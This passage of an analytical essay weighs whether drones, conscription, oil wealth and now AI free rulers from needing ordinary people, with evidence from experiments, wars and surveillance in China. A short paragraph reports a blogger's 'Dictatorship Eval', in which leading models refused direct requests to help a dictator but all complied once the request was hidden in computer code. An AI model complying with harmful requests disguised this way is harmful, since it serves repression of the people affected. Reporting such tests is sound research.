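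For their later book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) ran a similar experiment with 1,000 people chosen to represent the American population and 1,202 recruited online. The story given to participants described al-Qaeda camps in Yemen. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the strongest level of support were 28 percent lower for an attack by paratroopers than for a drone strike. In the online sample, they were about 36 percent lower. Support for drones and crewed aircraft did not differ significantly in either sample. If Americans already think all air attacks are safe, drones make using force little more tempting than bombers already did.

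Another experiment in the book tested moral hazard more directly. About 1,150 people read that American forces might help Iraqi troops defend a bridge. Half learned that other options, such as sending the Iraqis weapons, would probably work, and half that they probably would not. A good alternative reduced support by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points for every kind of attack, including drone strikes. If drones made people careless, having a good alternative should not have affected support for drone strikes.

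Precise weapons may even make people less tolerant of mistakes. In a further experiment, the same number of civilians died in both versions, but people who had been led to expect few civilian deaths felt more regret than people who had expected more.

Even the small preference for drones may come from how the stories were written. Readers told that the president chose drones may assume that the place is too dangerous for soldiers or that the mission is minor, and may be reacting to that. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the design in three experiments but told people that the weather had determined which kind of force to use. Support for drones and ground troops was then the same.

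These experiments measure how people react to a brief scenario about a war that has not started. They cannot show how people react after months of actual casualties, or how a president behaves when he expects none. Singer, Kaag and Kreps were also writing about politicians, who may believe that voters will not accept casualties even if voters would.

### Whether a draft lowers it

The evidence on public opinion is clearer for the draft. Horowitz and Levendusky (2011), in *Drafting Support for War*, used survey experiments to show that Americans are less willing to support a war if conscripts would fight it. They trace the effect to self-interest, as Kant would have expected. Peace Science Digest describes a later study by Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen, in which a draft reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans. Support among Democrats rose again if they read that the draft would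 spread the sacrifice more equally. A draft that people consider fair may therefore reduce support for war less than one they consider unfair.

Politicians also respond to the risk that war poses to their own families. The economist Eoin McGuirk and his colleagues studied congressional votes on conscription during the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They compared members with draft-age sons to those with draft-age daughters, since a child's sex is a matter of chance. Tufts Now's *How Personal Interest Sways Politicians' Votes* (2024) reports that members voted for the draft about 58 percent of the time, and that having a draft-age son reduced this by 7 to 11 percentage points. This is good evidence that leaders are more willing to go to war when other people's children will do the fighting, although the votes were about drafting men and mostly took place after the country had decided to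 fight.

The draft also seems to have affected how the United States fought in Vietnam. Until late 1969, local boards chose whom to call up, and deaths were 32 percent higher in counties without close elections than in counties with them, according to Atkinson et al. A national lottery then spread the risk, and the government could no longer shield the voters it most needed. Total deaths fell sharply and the gap between counties closed. The lottery accounts for only part of the fall, because President Nixon had begun bringing troops home in the summer of 1969.

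*Drafting restraint* (Margulies, 2024) examined 177 states between 1816 and 2011 and found that those with conscription did not start fewer conflicts and, if anything, started more. Countries that expect to fight are more likely to conscript, which could hide a restraining effect. But Margulies also notes that most drafts reach few people. Denmark conscripted only about 6.5 percent of the men in each age group, and more than 57 percent of eligible American men legally avoided service during the Vietnam War. A draft can make people dislike a war without making their leaders avoid it, especially if well-connected families can get their sons out.

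### Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2013

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into "hostilities" to stop after 60 days unless Congress approves. In March 2011 Barack Obama joined a NATO air campaign in Libya to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army. The bombing continued after the 60 days ran out in May.

Obama's lawyers argued that the Libya campaign did not count as hostilities because the United States had no troops on the ground, had suffered no casualties and was unlikely to suffer any, and because Libyan forces could hardly shoot back. The Pentagon's top lawyer disagreed, as did the acting head of the Justice Department office that normally settles such questions, but Obama overruled them.

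This is the closest any government has come to saying what the critics predicted. On this reading, a law that limited the president's power to fight stopped applying once Americans were safe enough. Crewed aircraft dropped most of the bombs, so the argument depended more on the weakness of Libya's defences than on drones.

Gallup found that 47 percent of Americans supported the Libya campaign in March 2011 and 39 percent in June. That month the House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the campaign, but it also refused to cut off most of the money. Because no American soldiers were dying, members of Congress could complain at little risk and had little need to force a decision. The campaign ended in October, after rebels killed Gaddafi.

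Two years later the public did help to prevent an attack. In August 2013 the Syrian army killed hundreds of people with nerve gas, and Obama planned to respond with cruise missiles, which would have put almost no Americans in danger. The British parliament voted against taking part. Obama then asked Congress for approval, but he looked likely to lose the vote, since only 36 percent of Americans supported the strikes. He called off the attack when Russia offered to have Syria's chemical weapons removed. Many Americans had opposed the strikes because they feared being drawn into another long war like the one in Iraq.

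But the public could stop Obama only because he had asked Congress for approval. In April 2017 Donald Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base without consulting Congress, and about half of Americans approved of the strike.

### Pakistan and Yemen

The drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen fit the forecast best. The United States carried out more than 400 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, killing more than 2,000 people. It first used a drone in Yemen in 2002 and has attacked targets there on and off since. Congress never voted on either campaign. Presidents relied on a law, passed a week after the September 2001 attacks, that allowed force against those responsible.

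In a 2015 Pew survey, 58 percent of Americans approved of drone strikes against extremists in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, and 35 percent disapproved. A president probably could not have sent soldiers or crewed bombers into Pakistan a hundred times in a single year, as Obama did with drones in 2010. Pakistan's government would also have found soldiers or bombers much harder to tolerate, so drones reduced its resistance as well as that of American voters.

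There was some restraint on drone strikes. Journalists and human rights groups counted the civilian dead, and in May 2013 Obama announced that he would allow strikes outside war zones only if it was nearly certain that no civilians would die. This fits Walsh and Schulzke's finding that people expect more of precise weapons. But Obama set these rules himself, and Trump loosened them in 2017.

Meanwhile, the United States was fighting a much larger war in Afghanistan, where drones were only one weapon among many. About 2,400 American service members died there in twenty years, compared with 58,000 in Vietnam, where American ground troops fought for about eight years. Americans tolerated the war in Afghanistan for much longer, probably because far fewer soldiers died and all of them were volunteers. This suggests that ending the draft weakened public restraint on war more than drones did.

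### Iran in 2026

The war with Iran tested the forecast on a much larger scale. The United States and Israel began bombing the country on 28 February 2026. American forces carried out 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, using software that helped them choose targets in seconds, according to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace.

Singer had written that a leader would no longer need to unite the country before a war. Trump started this war without asking Congress or winning public support. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken as the war began, 27 percent of Americans approved of the strikes and 43 percent disapproved. In the first week of March, the Senate rejected a resolution to end the war by 53 votes to 47, and the House rejected another by 219 to 212. Almost all Republicans supported the president.

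But thirteen American service members died in the first two weeks of the war, including six in an Iranian attack in Kuwait and six in the crash of a refuelling aircraft. Iran also stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Oil rose above $100 a barrel, and by the end of March Americans were paying an average of more than $4 a gallon for petrol. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in early April, less than six weeks after the first strikes.

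Nobody outside the White House can be sure how much these costs influenced Trump. But the price of petrol affects nearly every voter, including those with no soldier in the family, and weapons that protect pilots can't keep it from rising. Kant listed more of war's burdens on the public than most drone critics did. An enemy that can't kill many soldiers may still be able to hurt the public in other ways, as Iran did with the help of cheap drones.

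### How the forecast did

The technical claim came true. Drones have let Americans kill people on the other side of the world without endangering the pilot, although a capable enemy can shoot down the aircraft.

The claim that leaders would need fewer people is partly true. Obama ran a campaign in Pakistan with a few hundred drone crews and analysts, but he needed about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan at the peak of that war. In Iran, weeks of bombing without an invasion did not bring down the government.

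The leverage claim is also partly true, and Brunstetter and Braun came closest to getting it right. American presidents have become freer to start small attacks and continue them for years. The public can still make a large or expensive war politically painful, though usually after it has begun. The experiments suggest that drones themselves did not change voters' minds much. Drones mattered more because they gave presidents a way to use force that voters hardly noticed.

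US presidents now use force abroad with less control from Congress than Congress intended when it passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973. But Truman went to war in Korea without a congressional vote in 1950, when the country still had a draft, so drones can be at most a small part of the reason.

The critics' argument about foreign wars, even if entirely right, does not show that Americans were becoming politically dispensable. The government still needs them to work, pay taxes and obey the law, and politicians need their votes. A president who can bomb Yemen without public support still needs it to raise the pension age. The villagers of north-west Pakistan had the least leverage over American drones, because they could not vote in American elections and the United States did not need them for anything. Their position was much like that of Iraqi villagers under British air control, except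 that the British needed Iraqi sheikhs to collect taxes and keep order afterwards, while the United States was not trying to govern Pakistan.

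## Why the forecasts missed, and where they did not

From the 1880s on, nine groups of writers expected technological change to make rulers depend less on ordinary people. The table leaves out Engels, who expected armies to need more men.

| Forecast | Technical claim | Need claim | Leverage claim | Outcome claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small forces with better weapons will hold colonies indefinitely | Partly true | Partly true | Partly true | Partly true |
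| Tanks and bombers will replace mass armies | Partly true | Did not come true | Did not come true | Still open |
| Engineers or managers will rule | Came true | Did not come true | Did not come true | Did not come true |
| The atomic bomb and air war will bring oligarchies or garrison states | Partly true | Partly true | Did not come true | Partly true |
| Modern weapons and propaganda will make dictatorships immune to revolt | Partly true | Did not come true | Did not come true | Partly true |
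| Computers will make most workers unnecessary | Partly true | Did not come true | Did not come true | Did not come true |
| The industrial working class will lose its power | Came true | Partly true | Partly true | Partly true |
| People will lose rights when rulers stop needing conscripts | Partly true | Came true | Partly true | Did not come true |
| Drones will free leaders from public restraint on war | Came true | Partly true | Partly true | Partly true |

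Some of these scores were hard to decide. Colonial governments were as unfree as anyone expected, but the empires ended. The leverage claim about conscription is barely "partly true", and only because of the evidence about taxes. The outcome claim about tanks is still open because France never created the professional corps that Blum and Thorez feared.

The forecasts were partly right. No technical claim failed completely, and people lost at least some leverage in four of the nine cases, but no group got all four claims right. The forecasters were least accurate about how much power people would lose and how soon.

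### Six possible reasons

Many of the new machines needed large numbers of people. Bombers needed mechanics, armourers and factory workers, and railways made armies much bigger. A writer quoted by Onorato and colleagues observed in 1918 that Napoleon had about 62,000 men at Austerlitz, while the generals of 1918 commanded millions, because trains could now feed a hundred men as easily as one. But this depends on the machine. The Census Bureau's computers replaced almost all the statisticians who had done its tabulations.

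Rivalry between states also made rulers need more people. Both sides in the world wars had similar weapons, so each tried to outlast the other by mobilizing everyone it could. An army of millions was too expensive to hire at market wages, so governments conscripted. As armies grew, it also became harder to let richer men buy their way out, which France stopped allowing in 1872. The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites provided public services and took less for themselves so that people would accept fighting in such armies (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017). However, rivalry has this effect only if large numbers of people help to win wars. The United States ended its draft in 1973, during its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

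A third possibility is that weapons became cheap and spread. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and beat Italy at Adwa, and nine countries now have the atomic bomb that Orwell thought only three or four could make. This explains why weak states and guerrillas did better than expected, but not the revolutions of 1989 in Poland and East Germany, where the protesters had no weapons. Governments can also buy cheap weapons, and in Myanmar the army soon bought the same kind of drones as the rebels.

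The men with the weapons could also refuse to use them, as Iranian conscripts did in 1979 and the KGB's Alpha unit did in Moscow in 1991. Such refusals account for many of the revolts that the forecasts had ruled out. But rulers can sometimes find men who will shoot. China's leaders did so in 1989 by bringing in units from other parts of the country, and Bahrain's monarchy had recruited many of its police abroad.

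The forecasts of the 1960s failed mainly because automation created new work. The number of Americans in work more than doubled between 1960 and 2019. But the new jobs often went to other people in other places. Appalachia, for example, stayed poor after the coal mines cut their workforce. The new jobs also did not always give workers the leverage they had before, because many were in places where unions were weak.

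Finally, people kept their rights through law and organization after rulers no longer needed their service or labour. No rich country took the vote away from its citizens when it stopped conscripting them. Black Mississippians gained the vote in the 1960s, just as machines were taking over cotton picking. But the law did not always protect people, even when employers needed their labour. The American constitution had guaranteed Black men the vote since 1870, yet from 1890 southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to take it from most of them, while planters still depended on Black workers.

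Most of these reasons explain why rulers still needed people as mechanics, conscripts, workers or obedient policemen. If machines ended those needs, ordinary people would have to rely for political power mainly on cheap weapons, or on laws and organizations they already had.

### Which claim failed

Suppose people predict that a new bridge will ruin a town's ferrymen, and the ferrymen prosper. That gives ferrymen in other towns some reason not to worry, unless the bridge never opened, in which case the ferrymen's success is no evidence of what bridges do to ferrymen.

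Four of the nine forecasts were completely wrong that rulers or employers would stop needing ordinary people: those about tanks and bombers, rule by engineers, dictatorships immune to overthrow, and automation. People were still needed, so they unsurprisingly kept their leverage. These four failures therefore provide very little evidence about what would happen if a technology did replace people.

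In the other five cases, the claim that rulers would need people less was at least partly true, and in four of them people lost some leverage. The exception was the atomic bomb, which let the American government manage with fewer soldiers without reducing its citizens' leverage. This pattern should worry anyone who is reassured by the record of past forecasts, although it rests on very few cases. It may also reflect bias, since someone who concludes that rulers needed people less may be readier to see a loss of leverage.

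The record is more reassuring about how much people lost. Industrial workers lost strikes and pay but kept their votes, and ending conscription did not lead to cuts in pensions. But these people had become dispensable in only one way. A man the army no longer wanted could still go on strike, and a redundant miner could still vote in a close election. None of the nine cases shows what happens when rulers can do without people's work, fighting and obedience all at once.

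### Oil as a test

Oil gives a better test of the leverage claim because oil revenue replaces taxes. Relatively few workers can produce most of a country's exports, and much of the money goes straight to the government. Political scientists call a government that depends on such income a *rentier state*. If people have leverage because rulers need their taxes, they should have less leverage where rulers have oil.

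Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether a country's exports of oil, gas and coal predicted how democratic it was five years later. He used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, measuring exports as a share of national output and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for the country's earlier democracy score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, and whether it belonged to the OECD.

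Ross found that a rise of one standard deviation in dependence on these exports, roughly a typical difference between countries, lowered the score by about half a point. A country as dependent as Nigeria or Kuwait, where these exports made up about 45 percent of output, lost about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs far more people and most of the money from it goes to private owners.

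It is less clear that taxes are the reason. Ross found that countries which relied more on taxing people and companies were more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the effect of oil by only 17 percent. Controlling for government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and for military spending by 6 percent. These measures are crude, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, and who said that heavy taxes there had caused revolts instead.

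A more basic problem is that Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil. One way around this is to compare each country only with its own past. Ross mentions in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged the claim that resource income weakens democracy, using data going back to 1800. They studied 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, and in only eight did democracy seem to fall as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. When they analysed up to 163 countries together, more oil went with slightly more democracy, if anything.

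In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. The first was that Haber and Menaldo had studied the 53 countries without a comparison group. Countries with oil did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without it did so much faster, so oil may still have slowed democratization.

The second objection was about how much oil money governments received. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments seized their assets in the 1960s and 1970s. According to a study that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from about half in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

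| Period | Rate at which countries became democracies |
|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | About the same with and without oil |
| After 1980 | More than twice as high without oil |

This timing supports the leverage claim, since having oil made little difference to democracy until rulers received most of the money from it. But the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the date assumed for that change. An extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984.

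Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil's harm to democracy is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil and British protection helped tiny states such as Qatar survive when larger neighbours might otherwise have absorbed them. Similar states without oil have mostly disappeared, so nobody can compare the two. Elsewhere, Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while producing a lot of oil. Ross's figures partly support this argument, since the effect of oil shrank by about 60 percent when he allowed for conditions peculiar to the peninsula.

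If oil weakens people's leverage, falling production should restore some. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose output per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic, though this exaggerates the effect because much of the world was becoming more democratic too. Relative to the general trend among these oil producers, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 after 15 years. Their scores had not been rising faster than the trend before the peak, which makes it more likely that falling output was the cause. Government revenue also fell and protests became more common, as the theory predicts. But these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

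Schmoll and Swenson say in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that there is still no consensus that oil harms democracy in general, but there is substantial evidence that it helps authoritarian governments survive. Andersen and Ross similarly think that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on existing democracies. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Guyana, a poorer country with weaker institutions, began pumping oil in 2019. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally changed Guyana's politics, though it has had only a few years to do so.

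The leverage claim therefore looks partly true of taxpayers. Rulers who don't need people's taxes can more easily refuse them rights, but people who already have secure rights usually keep them. These rulers don't necessarily neglect their people, either. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. But in May 2024 its emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

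Oil doesn't make people completely dispensable, however. A ruler with oil still needs soldiers, police and oil workers, and the shah of Iran fell when he lost all three.

### What a run of misses can tell us

Someone who knew only the scores of the nine forecasts might still want to estimate the odds for a tenth. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula for this kind of problem, called the *rule of succession*. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and nobody knows anything else about it except that it can either happen or not, then:

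chance that it happens next time = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Laplace assumed that before the first trial, every chance of success between 0 and 1 was equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a few misses can't lead to the conclusion that success is impossible.

How many of the nine forecasts were hits depends on what counts as one. If all four claims must come true, there were none, and the chance that the next forecast will be a hit is (0 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2), or 1/11, about 9 percent. If both the leverage claim and the outcome claim need only be partly true, there were three hits (colonial rule, the industrial working class, and drones), and the chance is (3 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2), or 4/11, about 36 percent.

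Neither figure means much. The formula assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, like repeated tosses of one bent coin. A machine gun in Sudan and a computer in a bank are not the same coin. It matters a great deal, for example, whether the machine really replaced people:

| Cases | Number | People lost some leverage | Laplace's estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
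| Need claim did not come true | 4 | 0 | 1/6 (17%) |
| Need claim at least partly true | 5 | 4 | 5/7 (71%) |

These estimates rest on even fewer cases, so they are not reliable either. But they show that the same record can look comforting or alarming depending on which past cases resemble the next one. For a forecast about AI, for example, asking whether AI will really replace people is more useful than counting past misses.

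Laplace used his formula to work out the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, given that it had risen every day for 5,000 years, and got about 1.8 million to one. He added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood why the sun rises.

The nine forecasts are also a biased sample, because they are the ones people remember. If a historian found nine more in old newspapers, and all four claims had come true in five of them, the strict estimate would rise from 1/11 to (5 + 1) ÷ (18 + 2), or 30 percent. If all nine had missed instead, it would fall to 5 percent.

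Some of the forecasts may also have missed because people heeded them, as Truman's officials may have heeded warnings about a garrison state. A miss of that kind is no reason to dismiss the next warning. But there is little direct evidence that people heeded most of the other forecasts, so this can't excuse all the misses.

A long run of real failures can end when the reason for them disappears. Engineers had been proposing a tunnel under the English Channel since 1802. Britain stopped the digging in the 1880s because it feared an invasion, and again in 1975 because the government was short of money. Laplace's formula would have given the next attempt poor odds. But by the 1980s Britain no longer feared a French invasion and private investors were willing to pay for the tunnel, which opened in 1994.

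## The forecast today: whether AI makes ordinary people dispensable

Most writers who expect AI to make ordinary people politically dispensable accept that earlier machines did not. They argue that each earlier machine replaced people in one role while rulers still needed them in others, and that AI could replace people in nearly every role.

### What the forecast claims

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but more because neither can function without them. Labour has received about 60 percent of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of it. Firms therefore mostly make what people want, and governments have a reason to look after the workers they tax.

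If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and most tax would come from companies that own or use AI. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that insisted on human managers might lose customers to faster rivals, and a government that insisted on human officials might fall behind other governments. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people get richer and keep their elections but have less and less influence over what happens. In the worse one, people can't afford land, energy or food, because AI systems make more profitable use of those resources.

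In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. A government funded by oil gains little revenue from educated citizens, so it has little reason to build schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and still takes people to manage, whereas AI keeps improving and could also staff the army and the civil service.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about people who seize power. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate. The report argues that advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them, so strikes and civil disobedience might no longer work.

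*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted. Von Knebel then asks which of those causes automation would weaken. He concludes that the automation of labour and rising inequality threaten democracy most, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger. He did not measure these effects, so the ranking is a judgement, but it fits the record of the last sixty years, in which industrial workers lost more from machines and trade than citizens lost from the end of conscription.

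One of his reasons is that the rich have less to fear from democracy when they can move their wealth abroad, because voters then can't tax it very heavily. Oil wells can't be moved, and von Knebel suspects that wealth from AI may not be mobile either. Whether it is depends on which part of AI earns the money. A company can't easily move a data centre, but it can copy a trained model to another country in hours.

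### What is new about AI

A calculator did arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide what to calculate. *General-purpose AI*, meaning AI that can do many kinds of work, including new kinds, may do both. Economists explained that work did not run out after the 1960s because automation created new tasks for people, but this time AI may be able to do the new tasks too.

In the earlier example of making a car, automation cut the workers' share of income from 60 to 50 percent. Ten new tasks brought it back to 60, but only because people did all ten. If AI does eight of them, the share recovers only to 52 percent. If AI does all ten, the share stays at 50, and the next round of automation cuts it from there.

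AI might also let rulers use force without relying on people who can refuse. Arendt thought only robot soldiers could free a ruler from needing anyone's cooperation. Earlier weapons all had crews, and even a drone over Pakistan had a pilot in Nevada who could have refused.

### How many people AI needs

AI takes far fewer people to build and run than bombers and tanks, which took millions, but it still needs human direction, even at the companies that make it. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to the news site Decrypt. The company also said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, sounded less cautious and called AI's help in building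 its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The 88 percent figure counts against the idea that AI has already made people unnecessary. But the people it describes are highly paid specialists, and a large data centre usually employs a few hundred people or fewer once it is running. If AI needs only these workers, that need does not protect others, such as bus drivers.

Physical work is harder to automate. In a trial that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96 percent of the time. That is good for a trial, but a robot that fails once in 25 attempts needs somebody nearby. The same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of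 100 attempts, which is impressive for a general-purpose model but too unreliable for a job such as cleaning.

### Whether people find other work

The early evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to study Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of these young workers fell by 13 percent relative to workers in less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall. Almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the American labour market as a whole. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 workers to their pay records and found chatbots had changed average earnings and hours by a percent or two at most.

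These results are compatible if employers are hiring fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have, which is how Donald Michael, writing in 1962, expected automation to proceed. But the results reflect the effects of AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are little help in predicting the next ten years.

Some jobs may survive because customers want a person to do them. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would prefer a human teacher. But they doubt that anyone would pay for one, because parents without wages couldn't afford to and a government that gains nothing from educated workers would have no reason to. Their point about the government holds only if it can also ignore the parents' votes.

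### Rivalry and cheap weapons

Rivalry between states used to make rulers conscript and educate more people, because numbers helped win wars. Kulveit and colleagues expect this rivalry to have the opposite effect once AI fights and governs better than people, since no government will want to be the last to rely on humans.

War has not reached that point. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. Some of the robots carried machine guns, and others laid or cleared mines. But soldiers controlled the machines from a distance, and Ukraine still had hundreds of thousands of people in its forces. The attack shows that machines can take over some of the most dangerous work in a war, but not that a country can fight one without a large army.

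Cheap weapons might make citizens more dangerous to their governments again. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will be widely available outside governments within two decades, which could give rulers a reason to keep people content. He points out that this would also arm terrorists. Governments can buy such weapons too, as Myanmar's army did.

The most advanced AI is harder to get than a drone, and most dictatorships have to rent it. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, gives the example of a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from using the two most advanced models of another company, Anthropic. The company then shut off both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler who depends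 on such systems gives leverage to American companies and officials, but not to his own people.

### Whether a dictator can automate his subordinates

Gunitsky, a political scientist, was summarizing an article that he and the security expert Bruce Schneier published in *Foreign Affairs*. It begins with an old problem for dictators, which is that a talented general can win a war but can also stage a coup. Dictators therefore tend to appoint loyal mediocrities, and they govern badly as a result. AI seems to solve this problem, because it can watch subordinates or replace them.

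A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The head of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, has said that some of its newsreaders don't exist, and that one advantage is that nobody can arrest them. They also can't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she ran onto a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years.

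Gunitsky and Schneier think a dictator who automates his state will only exchange one kind of dependence for another. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. They decide which threats he hears about and can delay a warning without anyone noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who abandoned the emperor Nero for a rival. Russia's government seems to understand the problem. When computer specialists fled the country in 2022, it offered those who stayed subsidized mortgages and exemption from conscription. A few engineers may be enough to run a system, but a government can't know in advance which few, so it has to keep them all happy.

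This is a good argument that dictators will remain insecure, but a much weaker one that ordinary people will keep their leverage. If ten thousand engineers can bring down a ruler and ten million other people can't, the ten million are dispensable. Hume made the same point about the sultan of Egypt, who needed only his guards' support. The engineers may lose their leverage too. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon run without engineers, although they can't yet, judging by DeepMind's figures.

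Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that software may find a dissident, but police still have to arrest him, and they can shirk or disobey. This argument covers more people than one about AI engineers, because a country has far more police officers and they come from more ordinary families.

In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa expects the same surveillance to find disobedient officials too. Officials who leak documents, stall or refuse to cooperate have often protected democracy, and she thinks autocrats will remove them unless democracies pass laws to protect them. Zero Trust partly supports both sides. It caught thousands of officials, but local governments disliked it so much that they began to roll it back in 2019. They were able to because Beijing still needed them to govern.

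### Armed machines at home

Governments still rely almost entirely on people to use force against their own citizens. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot that an officer controlled. In November 2022 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. Neither case involved a machine that chose its own targets.

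Controlling a crowd also differs from fighting at Lyptsi, where anyone who moved was probably an enemy. Police have to clear a street, tell organizers from passers-by and make arrests, and today's robots do all of this badly. Shooting into a crowd is technically much easier for them. So machines might replace the soldiers a ruler needs for a massacre well before they replace police in everyday work.

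Developers train many AI models to refuse harmful requests, but these refusals may not stop a dictator. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, a blogger reports that some leading models refused direct requests that would help a dictator, but all of them complied when the blogger hid the request in computer code. A government that trained its own model could also leave the refusals out, which would be much easier than removing a conscript's reluctance to shoot his neighbours.

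### Surveillance and protest in China

A ruler who can stop protests before they grow may never have to order anyone to shoot protesters. Page (2026) notes in *AI and democracy* that East Germany needed roughly one secret policeman or informer for every 60 people. A government could instead assign an AI agent to every citizen to read their messages, look for early signs of disloyalty, and warn or report them.

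Censorship is already partly automated. China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, far more than human reviewers could follow, so the big platforms turned to software that scans text, pictures and video as people post them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Democracies use some of these tools too. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* describes both democratic and authoritarian governments expanding surveillance of groups such as journalists and human rights defenders.

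The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have produced the best evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces protest. They compared 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. After unrest in an area, its government bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras in the next quarter. The economists tested whether these purchases worked by using the weather, which governments can't control and which affects protest, since people protest more on fine days. Fine weather increased protests less in places that had bought more facial recognition. Those places may also have strengthened their police in other ways, but the result is difficult to explain if the cameras had no effect.

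*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, points out that people in China still protest. In November 2022, crowds in several cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns. Police later traced many of the protesters through their phones, but within two weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions, which were failing anyway. PRIO accepts that surveillance may be preventing some protests, though nobody can count them.

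Surveillance also makes errors, which create what Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call a calibration dilemma. Suppose a city of ten million contains 1,000 people who might organize a revolt, and a system identifies 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 potential organizers and about 100,000 harmless people. Arresting them all would create many new enemies. If the police set the system to flag only one harmless person in 10,000, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms but might miss most of the potential organizers. According to the article, this dilemma is why China swings between tightening and sudden loosening.

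Repression also makes the data that the software learns from less reliable, because frightened people stop writing what they think and leave fewer examples of real dissent. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with Chinese censorship data, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The software was less accurate where there had been more censorship, especially in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they really thought.

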